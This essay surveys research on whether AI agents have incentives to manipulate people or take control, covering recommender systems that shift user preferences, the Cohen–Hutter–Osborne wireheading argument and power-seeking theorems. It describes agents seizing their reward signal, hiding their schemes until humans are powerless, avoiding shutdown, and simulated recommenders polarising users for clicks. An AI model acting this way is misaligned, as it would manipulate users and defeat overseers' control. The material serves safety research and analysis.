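The path through the user's opinions has two arrows. Designers can do little about the first, because any post may change somebody's mind. Everitt's team proposes cutting the second by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate, fixed model predicts the original user would have made, rather than for real clicks. The system still has a reason to find posts that this user would like, but changing the user no longer increases its reward. In the example above, the fixed model would assign 0.5 to a neutral post and 0.3 to a provocative one at every step, so provocation would bring less reward at any discount factor.

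For this to work, the model must leave out the effect of earlier posts on the user. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered only that post. Carey and colleagues suggest training it on data from users who have each seen only one post.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which Everitt co-authored, partly corrects his earlier work by arguing that the diagram of this fix is ambiguous. Engineers commonly model users from records of past clicks, which contain people's reactions to what earlier systems showed them. If provoked users clicked more, the model can learn that provocation leads to clicks, and a recommender that maximises predicted clicks then has a reason to provoke users.

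Kenton's team checks for this by asking whether the system would end up with a different policy if people reacted differently to its posts. A system that learned its model from past reactions would. More excitable people would have left different records, which would have produced a different model and so a different policy. The recommender is therefore influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though its diagram has no path through their opinions. Kenton's team concludes that the graphical test is reliable only if no relationship between variables depends on another, apart from the agent's own decision rule. The recommender doesn't meet this condition, because the rule for predicting clicks depends on how people respond to posts.

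The fix could still work in principle, but the objection makes it harder to carry out. Designers need data from people whom no recommender has yet influenced, and they may not be able to tell whether they have it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that when a system learns from its users repeatedly, it becomes hard to know whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

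Even when the fix removes an agent's reason to change people, the agent may still change them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) reports simulations in which users' preferences kept drifting after the researchers removed the control incentive, because an accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics. Carey's team adds that removing the incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable can stand in for it. For example, a system with some reason to alter people's moods could easily alter their opinions too, even if it has no reason to.

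### Searching a model for what would convince someone

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, observe that a sufficiently detailed model of someone could be used to deceive them, by working backwards from a belief to what they would need to see or hear to be convinced of it. Suppose a model predicts what a voter will believe after reading a given message. A planner can try thousands of messages on the model and send only the one that produces the belief it needs. Sadigh's car searches its driver model in much the same way, but tries manoeuvres instead of messages. A planner and a human model are therefore enough for manipulation, without a component built specially for it, provided that some belief would be useful to the agent's goal.

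This is hard to avoid by keeping AI systems ignorant of people, because they need the same knowledge to be helpful. Critch and Krueger describe a doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient who has had severe reactions to it. The doctor's intern knows about the allergy. If he could not consider that she might be mistaken, he would have to conclude that she wanted to harm the patient or that the allergy had gone. Because he can infer that she doesn't know, he asks her about it. An assistant that understood people's mistakes this well could correct them or take advantage of them, so Critch and Krueger call research on inferring human beliefs "dual use".

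They also describe a slower danger. A system that knew someone's preferences precisely could satisfy the short-term ones to gain the person's trust, and exploit that trust later. As with the five provocative posts, the agent would prepare for a long time, possibly giving up reward along the way, for a reward at the end, so only an agent with a long horizon would have a reason to do it. Until the system exploited the trust, neither the person nor anyone judging the system by user satisfaction would have a complaint.

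The level of detail the model needs is uncertain, and presumably depends on what the agent wants the person to believe. A crude model was enough to make drivers brake, but o3 did no better than chance against a bot whose beliefs it had to discover.

### Which version of a person should judge?

Teachers and therapists change what people want, often for the better, so a ban on all influence would rule out much of what people hope to get from AI. The person being changed is the obvious judge of which changes are acceptable, but may give one answer beforehand and the opposite answer afterwards. Carroll and colleagues argue that this problem would remain even if the AI knew everyone's preferences perfectly.

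Their first example is Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order a burger. Suppose the assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does. It talks her out of the worries, and she ends up eating badly but contented and grateful to it, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the original request.

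To state the problem formally, they write θ for a person's cognitive state, meaning everything that affects how the person judges what happens, and R_θ for the reward function that goes with it. The agent's actions can change θ. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal according to every R_θ that the person could come to have. Designers must then choose whose judgement counts, and Carroll and colleagues examined eight ways to do so:

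| Whose judgement scores the outcome | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person as they are at each moment | The agent gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person as they are at the end | Objections from earlier selves count for nothing |
| The person as they were at the start | The agent holds the person to old wishes, or pursues them into a life the person comes to hate |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | The agent gets no credit for helping the person improve on that, and harmful influence can still pay |
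| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often the agent may do nothing at all |
| The person at each moment, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the agent is less capable |
| One version that the designers consider correct | The designers must choose it, and the agent may still move the person away from it |
| Every version the person could become, none of which may end up worse off than without the AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

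In the example for the first row, an AI can turn a man, again called Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 before he is converted and at +100 afterwards. A system that scores each step by Bob's judgement at that step loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so it converts him if its horizon is three steps or longer.

Scoring by Bob's initial preferences, which is roughly what a fixed model of the original user does, protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he already believes the theories when the system starts, the system will keep him believing them and draw him back if he begins to doubt. This method can also change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life if he became one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will urge him into poetry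 and keep him there even though he is miserable.

Carroll and colleagues argue that Bob's case seems easy because of its story, not the structure of the problem. A converted conspiracy theorist is a poor judge of his own conversion, but with the same numbers, Bob could be a child who hates practising the piano and will later be glad that someone insisted. We might then admire the influence. An agent that knew only the numbers could not tell the two cases apart. Carroll's team is still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled these questions.

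Others have looked for the missing information in people's views about how they should change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* makes this case in its title. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a meta-preference for "bounded influence", which caps how far a system may shift someone's preferences in a single step and in total over a given period. In education, the standard might be how much a human tutor would change a pupil. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that designers need to know why a preference changed, because a change that follows careful thought deserves more weight than the wavering of someone still undecided.

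A cap on how much an agent may change a person seems useful, because long planning horizons reward slow, cumulative influence. But it limits only the size of the change, and an agent could stay within it while making the person easier to please. Judging influence by its cause, such as whether the person changed their mind through careful thought, is closer to the ordinary idea of manipulation, but a capable persuader may work by giving people things to think carefully about.

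### From an incentive to behaviour

A trained system can have an instrumental control incentive without manipulating anyone, and manipulation may not even be its best policy. In the click example, the incentive exists at every discount factor above zero because the user's later opinions always affect the total, but when the discount factor is below 0.4, the best policy is to leave the user alone.

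Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that observes whether a user prefers comedy or drama. The user will watch anything that is either to their taste or addictive, so showing what the user likes and showing addictive material both succeed every time. Both policies are therefore optimal under the system's objective, and which one it learns will depend on details of its training that do not appear in the diagram.

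The definition also concerns optimal policies, and real systems are not optimal. Carey and colleagues say that incentives predict behaviour only imperfectly, and that the prediction assumes the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. Training may never find the kind of influence that would increase reward. If it takes five provocative posts to shift a user, the recommender first loses one expected click in total, and a training algorithm that rarely tries five in a row will mostly learn that provocation reduces clicks. Carroll and colleagues note that, during training, an agent with a horizon shorter than N steps cannot carry out a form of influence that takes N steps. These limits are less reassuring for agents that are better at searching for plans.

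It also matters whether the training process or the running system does the adapting. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. By that standard, most systems trained by reinforcement learning are not agents once training stops, because their policies no longer change. The training process is the agent, and any manipulation in the finished policy comes from training. An agent that plans with a human model can still adapt as it runs. Sadigh's car recalculated its plan after every step, so a change in its model of the driver would change its behaviour without further training.

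## Would it try to take control from the people who direct it?

An agent whose reward depends on people can get more of it by changing those people, or by taking over the equipment that turns their judgements into reward. Researchers call the second option wireheading. According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wrote in 2005 that an advanced AI rewarded by humans might manipulate or threaten them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made a similar point and suggested that the problem may get worse for agents that act over longer timescales.

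In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) formulated this worry as an argument from six stated assumptions. According to Cohen's summary, the assumptions imply that a sufficiently advanced agent planning over the long term in a world it has to learn about would cause everyone to die.

### The number on the box

Cohen explained the central idea with a thought experiment in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box has a screen that shows, as a number from 0 to 1, how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera points at the screen, and software reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. Nobody can write a complete program of the real world for the agent, so it has to learn from experience how its actions affect that reward. The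 designers also can't just type in "make the world better", because nobody has a convincing way to turn that sentence into a rule for choosing actions.

Two models fit everything the agent has seen so far. In the "distal" model, its reward is the number on the box, while in the "proximal" model, it is the number the camera records. The two make the same predictions until something comes between the box and the camera.

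If someone holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it up to the camera while the box shows 0.4, the agent receives a reward of 1, which refutes the distal model. No observation could refute the proximal model this way, because all the agent's evidence about reward comes through the camera. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe this as a failure to distinguish a message from what it refers to. People send a reward to say that something in the world pleases them, but the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them.

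The box already measures perfectly what people care about, so a better measure would not help. For this reason, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) separates wireheading from other ways of exploiting a reward. Designers can fix ordinary loopholes by specifying the reward more carefully, but to prevent wireheading they need an agent that cannot gain control of the reward signal.

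An interviewer asked whether trainers could cover the camera themselves a few times and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need some signal for this, such as a button. The proximal model would then become "the number the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button", which again fits all the evidence. This model is slightly more complicated than the previous one, and he left open whether enough such tricks could make an agent disregard it.

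### From a sheet of paper to a takeover

Cohen restated the six assumptions in a 2022 essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In slightly plainer words, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent thinks up hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a human does.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act rationally on that understanding.
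3. It is unlikely to have a large built-in bias against the proximal model and in favour of the distal one.
4. An experiment to tell the two models apart is possible and costs little, according to both of them.
5. If we cannot conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a suboptimal agent in a game, if winning is possible.

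By the first and third assumptions, the agent takes both models seriously. By the second and fourth, it tests them, for instance with a sheet of paper. A long planning horizon first matters here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest work earns the agent 0.6 per step and control of the camera would earn it 1. It gives the proximal model a probability of only 1%, and a test costs one step's reward. With a discount factor of γ, the test is worthwhile when

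0.01 × (1 − 0.6) × γ / (1 − γ) > 0.6,

which requires γ to be above about 0.993. An agent that cares only about the next few rewards would not bother.

The test refutes the distal model, and from then on the agent tries to maximise the number the camera records. It could tape a 1 over the lens, but people would notice and switch the agent off. Because the agent can predict that this response would end its reward, people become obstacles. The interviewer suggested that the agent might do something easier than taking over the world, such as altering its own code. Cohen answered that the agent would still expect someone to shut it down the next day.

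The last two of the argument's six assumptions are that there is probably some way to secure the reward permanently and that people will probably fail to prevent it. In his essay, Cohen adds that any such scheme must escape detection until people are powerless to stop it. An agent would presumably need a good model of people to do that, although none of the assumptions includes one.

Even an agent that nobody could switch off would have a reason to keep protecting its reward, since a comet might hit the camera. Cohen says it would act to raise its chance of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. According to *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford summary of the research, the agent can always use more energy to protect its sensors, so it would compete with people for energy and leave them none for growing food. People would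 therefore be in its way even if they had stopped trying to interfere. Cohen and Hutter had already suggested in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) that stable wireheading could plausibly require control of all existing infrastructure.

The horizon matters even more at this stage. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step until some accident ends it, and the chance of an accident is q per step. Its expected discounted reward is

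1 / [1 − γ(1 − q)].

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at each step, discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per step, and has a 0.1% chance per step of an accident that ends all later reward. With γ = 0.9, eliminating accidents would raise its expected total reward from 9.91 to 10, an increase of less than 1%. With γ = 0.9999, the total would rise from 909 to 10,000, about elevenfold. An agent with a long enough horizon can therefore gain far more by removing small risks, including the risk that someone will intervene, than by anything it does in the meantime.

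### How plausible are the assumptions?

The claim that no observation can refute the proximal model is close to a logical truth. The six assumptions are judgements about what is plausible, and Cohen says some agents would violate them.

The third depends most on the agent's circumstances. A program that has only seen chessboards could reasonably ignore the proximal model, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is a far simpler theory than one involving the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. Cohen thinks this protection disappears for agents that do economically useful work, because they need a detailed model of the real world anyway, and adding a camera to that model makes it only slightly more complex.

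Developers can design agents for which the second or fourth assumption is false. Cohen has constructed a pessimistic agent that would decline to run the experiment. A myopic agent would lose too much by running it, and an agent that has stopped learning could not run it. He expects few developers to choose such designs unless they are worried about this danger.

The fifth assumption looks weakest because it rests on inferring that something is probably possible from the lack of any argument that it is impossible. Perhaps no law of physics prevents an agent from securing a camera against all of humanity, but the agent would also need enough time and materials to do so before anyone noticed. Cohen's reply amounts to the sixth assumption. He doesn't make this claim about a human-level AI, or even an "Einstein-level" one, but only about a dangerously advanced AI, which he defines as one that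 could take over the world if it wanted to.

In the essay, written for a prize competition, Cohen assigned each assumption a probability of failing in a future where at least ten groups run very advanced long-term agents without trying to avoid the assumptions. He called his figures deliberately optimistic.

| Assumption | Share of agents | Chance that it fails for at least that share |
|---|---|---|
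| 1. Human-level hypotheses | 5% | 10% |
| 2. Rational learning | 40% / 80% / 90% | 40% / 10% / 5% |
| 3. No large bias against the proximal model | 35% / 75% / 90% | 25% / 10% / 3% |
| 4. Cheap experiments | 30% / 70% / 90% | 30% / 10% / 3% |
| 5. Possible unless ruled out | 10% | 15% |
| 6. Beats weaker opponents | 1% | 5% |

A single agent for which all six assumptions hold would be enough for catastrophe, so avoiding it this way requires at least one assumption to fail for every such agent. Cohen gave that a 10% chance. He added 20% for governments successfully banning dangerous agents, 28% for a single group or small alliance stopping everyone else from deploying them, and 3% for hardly anyone ever running them carelessly. The total is at most a 61% chance of survival, which leaves at least a 39% chance of existential catastrophe. The estimate is conditional on human-level AI arriving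 by 2070 and has no end date.

These are one author's figures from 2022, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising the 10% to 40% would reduce the minimum risk from 39% to 9%. Cohen also treats catastrophe as certain if the assumptions hold, even though several of them are only that something is "likely".

### Do trained agents seek reward?

The argument assumes that the agent is trying to get reward. Alexander Turner, an AI researcher, rejects this assumption in the blog post "Reward is not the optimization target". In his view, the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever thinking preceded it, and the trained agent need not care about reward at all. Cohen grants that this can happen. For example, a program that tries only to win at chess will collect a lot of reward without seeking any.

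Cohen replies that other tasks require an agent to work out what produces reward. Suppose an agent faces one unfamiliar video game after another and plays each 50 times. To do well, it must use the first few rounds to find out what produces reward in that game, and then do more of it. In a Twitter exchange that Cohen quotes, his opponents answered that people manage this by starting with some idea of what counts as success and adjusting it to the game. Cohen thinks this amounts to the same thing, because where reward measures success, looking for the source of success is looking for the source of reward. He argues that an agent that performs well in a wide variety of environments must be able to look for the source of reward, and would discover that this works in other tasks too.

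Part of the dispute is about humans, who learn partly from reward signals in the brain but mostly don't devote their lives to maximising dopamine. If all human desires came from learning from reward, the human example would suggest that reward-trained agents can come to care about things other than reward. Cohen argues that some desires must be innate, because many people feel sexual attraction before they have had any sexual contact. His opponents doubt that a genome could specify complex desires, because it doesn't determine where in the brain a concept such as death will form.

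Cohen considers the matter settled, but the video games seem to show only that a capable agent can seek reward when a task requires it, not that reward is its aim everywhere else. A person who quickly works out how a new game awards points doesn't usually try to take control of the scoreboard. Whether a trained agent would extend the strategy that far depends on how its training generalises, which is an empirical question.

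But Turner's objection is not very reassuring on its own. An agent that doesn't care about reward still has some aim, which may differ from the one its developers intended, and almost any aim might give it reasons to avoid interference.

### Do most goals favour gaining power?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, because these are useful for a wide range of final goals. This idea, called instrumental convergence, does not require the agent to care about reward signals. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of it mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). Turner also denies that trained agents must seek reward.

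They consider an agent that moves among a finite number of states and earns a fixed reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V* is the most discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can stay, or from which it can move to one other state and stay there, has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

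Turner and colleagues proved that if the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if any reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first state as the second. Under some further conditions, the same holds for which action is optimal, so most reward functions favour keeping options open over shutting down.

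Those results hold at any discount factor, but the strength of the tendency can depend on it. Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a corridor with nine rooms and then stay in whichever room it likes best. Draw the rewards for shutdown, the corridor and each room at random between 0 and 1. The chance that shutting down is optimal is then

0.5 − 0.4γ.

A myopic agent, with γ = 0, compares shutdown only with the corridor, so it has a 50% chance of preferring shutdown. As γ approaches 1, the corridor's reward stops mattering, and the agent prefers shutdown only if its reward exceeds that of the best of nine rooms. The chance of this is one in ten, or one in a hundred with 99 rooms. Turner's team also showed that for agents that maximise average reward, the limit as γ approaches 1, most reward functions favour moving towards larger sets of states in which the agent could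 end up permanently.

Real agents are not optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the results to many other decision-making procedures, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

None of these theorems shows that an agent would harm people. Turner's team only conjectures that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

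### The philosophers' objections

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that much of the case for catastrophe depends on a claim nobody has established. Even if power is useful for many goals, agents may not pursue it, and those that do may not pursue so much that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

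The bank example is less damaging to the theorems than it looks, because a reward function can already represent such scruples by giving certain states low rewards. But the theorems don't show whether trained agents would have these scruples. Thorstad illustrates this with his own preference for helping an old lady across the road over robbing her. One could shuffle his values so that he preferred robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the options would produce many more shuffled versions that favour crime. This doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing didn't pick his values at random, and training doesn't pick an agent's values at random either.

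He also objects to counting states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is an easy solution to the problem, or a sensible agent would treat all the dream states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents would do. This objection seems right, since in the corridor example the chance of shutdown fell from 10% to 1% only because there were more rooms.

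These objections do not refute Cohen's argument, which doesn't depend on counting reward functions. Cohen argues that evidence would lead an advanced agent to one aim, control of the reward signal.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts in "Instrumental Divergence" that agents may tend to keep their options open. According to Thorstad, Gallow denies that this gives them a reason to disempower humanity, since doing so might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also objects that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful true by definition, and therefore uninteresting.

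*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original idea. Tarsney considers agents that maximise expected utility and whose goals are unknown, with every outcome equally likely to be the one they prefer. He defines an agent as having more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over final outcomes. He proves that if one option allows everything a second option does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first option extends the range in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses it. Tarsney answers Gallow's complaint by saying that the results also show when an agent would give something up or take a risk to gain power.

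Real choices usually involve trade-offs, though, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict them all. Suppose an agent has two options and there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that likes three outcomes equally and dislikes the fourth prefers the first option, because it succeeds with certainty instead of with probability 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, because it succeeds with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. We therefore can't predict which option an agent will choose without knowing more about its goals.

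The predictions become firmer if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Almost any agent of this kind would want to take that chance, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt required it to give up too much. Suppose the worst outcome is worth 0, absolute power is worth 1, and an attempt leads to one or the other. An agent whose present prospects are worth 0.5 gains on average from an attempt that has more than a 50% chance of success, while an agent whose prospects are worth 0.95 needs more than a 95% chance. Such chances would be rare in a world where many parties check one another's power, and Tarsney thinks his results may predict relatively little in that case.

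He doesn't claim that seeking power always means taking it from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly a contest when people want different things and won't give way. Cohen's agent is in such a contest because it aims to have the camera covered and people don't want that.

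### Would any of this apply to language models?

The experiment with the sheet of paper is the step most likely to fail for a language model in ordinary use. Cohen told Hear This Idea that ChatGPT's users cannot enter rewards as they use it, and that developers must supply them in training. A model that receives no reward while in use cannot cover the camera and see whether its reward changes. It does receive reward during training, where long tasks might give it room to experiment. It might also learn from text how developers calculate reward, and then it would not need the experiment. Cohen expects learning during use to become valuable enough that few developers will give it up.

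Thorstad thinks language models are also less likely to misread their goals. Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he called far from the best model, whether it would do this if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what an agent would do, since the model only described its conduct and had nothing to gain by behaving differently. But it suggests that a language model can start with a good idea of what people mean by an instruction, whereas Cohen's agent has to work that out from a number.

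The same training weakens another protection. A chess program can ignore the proximal model because its training includes nothing about cameras or computers, but a language model's training data covers both extensively. Cohen made a similar point in 2022, predicting that many advanced agents would build on pre-trained world models and so have little bias against the proximal model.

The power-seeking theorems apply to a language model only to the extent that its choices depend on the outcomes it expects. Tests of current models' planning have not settled how much their choices depend on expected outcomes. The fifth and sixth assumptions are about what an agent can achieve, so building the agent from a language model would not by itself make them false.

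Cohen's reply to Turner becomes more relevant as developers train language models on a wider range of tasks. A model trained by reinforcement learning on a long series of unfamiliar tasks, each with its own scoring method, will be in much the same position as the agent with the video games.

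## Have AI agents learned to manipulate people?

In simulations, AI systems have repeatedly learned to manipulate people when doing so increased their reward. Real users have so far mostly encountered milder behaviour, such as flattery and excessive cheerfulness. Hardly any of these systems needed to plan beyond a person's next reaction, so they are better evidence about badly chosen rewards than about long-range planning.

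An agent may send a manipulative message for several reasons. It may have planned the message after predicting how it would change what the person does later. Training may have rewarded similar messages as soon as the agent sent them, regardless of what happened afterwards. Or the model may be imitating human manipulation in its training data. The messages can look identical whatever the cause. The best sign of a long horizon is that the agent accepts less reward now when doing so makes sense only because of how someone will behave later.

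### Recommenders with simulated users

In theory, a myopic recommender has no reason to invest in changing its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that a change in the training procedure can undo this protection even if the reward stays the same. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

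| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more right away but reduces the next step's reward by 1, so cooperation is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above 0.5. Krueger's team set the discount factor to 0. Under ordinary training the agents nearly always defected, as myopic agents should.

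The team then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. In large populations, the agents now often learned to cooperate. Those that happened to cooperate tended to have higher rewards by the next comparison, so the procedure copied them, even though no individual agent looked ahead.

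Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, went wrong even without a population. It cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, again with a discount factor of 0. An agent that seldom changes its behaviour mostly cooperates just after it has cooperated, so it attributes the reward from its previous move to its current one.

Krueger's team also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With population-based training, the recommender learned to predict clicks sooner and more accurately, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. Only recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly showed this extra drift, which suggests that weaker ones could not learn to benefit from changing users' interests. The team had built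 some drift into the simulation, so the finding is only that population-based training increased it.

They tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from any investment it made. This mostly worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the news simulation. A company that tests several versions of a recommender and keeps the one that retains the most users is using a similar selection procedure, whatever discount factor its engineers chose.

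*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* describes an actual sacrifice. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans had a Q-learning agent recommend 30 political posts in a row to a simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. The agent earned a reward for every click and had a discount factor of 0.999. In the simulation, posts from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users keener on their own side. The designers based this effect on research into real social media users.

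With a left-wing user, the trained agent spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what the user liked. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked on, and spent the second half showing left-wing posts to the user, who had become more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on partisan users it had not encountered in training. Centrists did not polarise in this simulation, and the agent showed them the posts they already preferred.

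The most partisan left-wing user clicked on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on right-wing posts with probability 0.1, so the agent lost 0.3 expected clicks each time it showed a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one. It could still gain clicks overall if right-wing posts made the user more interested in left-wing ones. Suppose each right-wing post multiplies the user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.1 (an invented figure). Seven of them lose the agent 2.1 expected clicks but raise that probability from 0.4 to 0.75, the highest value the simulation allowed. Each left-wing post then brings an extra 0.35 expected clicks, so the agent makes up the loss after six posts.

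This is long-range behaviour, though the agent had no explicit model of its users and found the strategy by trial and error over many simulated sessions. A simple rule, which recommended posts at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source, did about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy even though a less manipulative one worked nearly as well. The comparison is imperfect, because the simple rule's random posts included some from the opposing side and so polarised its users a little too.

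In their 2022 simulations, Carroll and colleagues measured what users lose when a recommender shifts their preferences. They scored the content users chose by how well it matched three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
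|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by shifting users' preferences towards ones that made their choices easier to predict. Judged by users' original preferences, their eventual choices had no value. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less.

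The penalised version was also rewarded for recommending content that users would have liked under their initial preferences and under those they would have developed with random recommendations. It left users' preferences much closer to what they would otherwise have been. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, though a company funded by advertising might not. Engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalised version, and also lower than with the myopic recommender.

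To apply such a penalty before releasing a recommender, its designers must predict how it will change people. Carroll's team trained a model to predict these changes using 10,000 recorded sequences of simulated choices. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the manipulative one's combined score, at 8.91 instead of 6.33. The team had also designed the simulation so that shifting preferences would benefit the recommender, and they note that this may not be true in every real setting.

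### Recommenders on real platforms

Carroll's team wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. It is hard to measure because researchers can see what people click on but not what they would have wanted without that influence. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examines whether Amazon's book recommender has made preferences harder to change over time. It uses Barrier-to-Exit, a measure of the effort a user must make to show the system that their tastes in some category have changed. A rising barrier would fit the theory that companies make their customers more predictable, but it would also fit a recommender that had become better at learning stable tastes and slower to forget them.

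Experiments can separate these explanations better, and one of the largest found little effect on political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not change significantly. This counts against the idea that ranking by engagement quickly makes people more partisan. It is weaker evidence about slow influence, since three months without the algorithm may not undo the effects of years with it. The experiment also did not compare long-horizon with myopic recommenders.

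*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a platform's temporary campaign to promote a social good had a lasting effect. People behaved differently during the campaign, the recommender adjusted what it showed them in response, and their engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The recommender prolonged the campaign's influence as a side effect of adapting to users' behaviour. People's tastes may not have changed, because the campaign could have revealed existing interests that the recommender had missed.

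None of these studies found a real recommender sacrificing clicks to reshape its users, but the components needed to build one are becoming available. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a model of human responses from the records of 2.5 million users of a Chinese short-video platform in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*. Several of the team work at ByteDance, the company that created TikTok. Their model reads up to 150 of a person's past reactions and predicts whether that person will like, share, save, dislike or comment on a given video.

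Li and colleagues then used a frozen copy of the human model to train a smaller recommender. The recommender proposes several items for the same person, the human model predicts the person's reaction to each, and those predictions serve as the reward. No real person has to see the items, and each item is scored for the same person in the same state, which live testing cannot do. They report that the small recommender matched or beat much larger language models at picking the item a user would prefer in public datasets of product and business reviews.

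The reward in these experiments was the predicted rating of a single item, so the recommender was not rewarded for changing people in ways that would raise later ratings. In principle, a developer could extend the horizon simply by adding each predicted reaction to the person's history before predicting the next one, much as Carroll's team did over ten steps. A recommender trained on the total predicted rating could then try out sequences of videos on the simulated person and keep those that made the person easier to please. Li's team did not do this, and errors in the human model would accumulate over a long sequence.

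### Games with human partners

Games let researchers study influence on real people over many moves with little risk to them. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joey Hong, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan used a cooking game in which two players must coordinate to serve meals. Their agents, trained entirely on recordings of people playing together, could steer a human partner towards a better strategy by combining behaviour from different recordings, even when no recorded player had carried out the whole manoeuvre.

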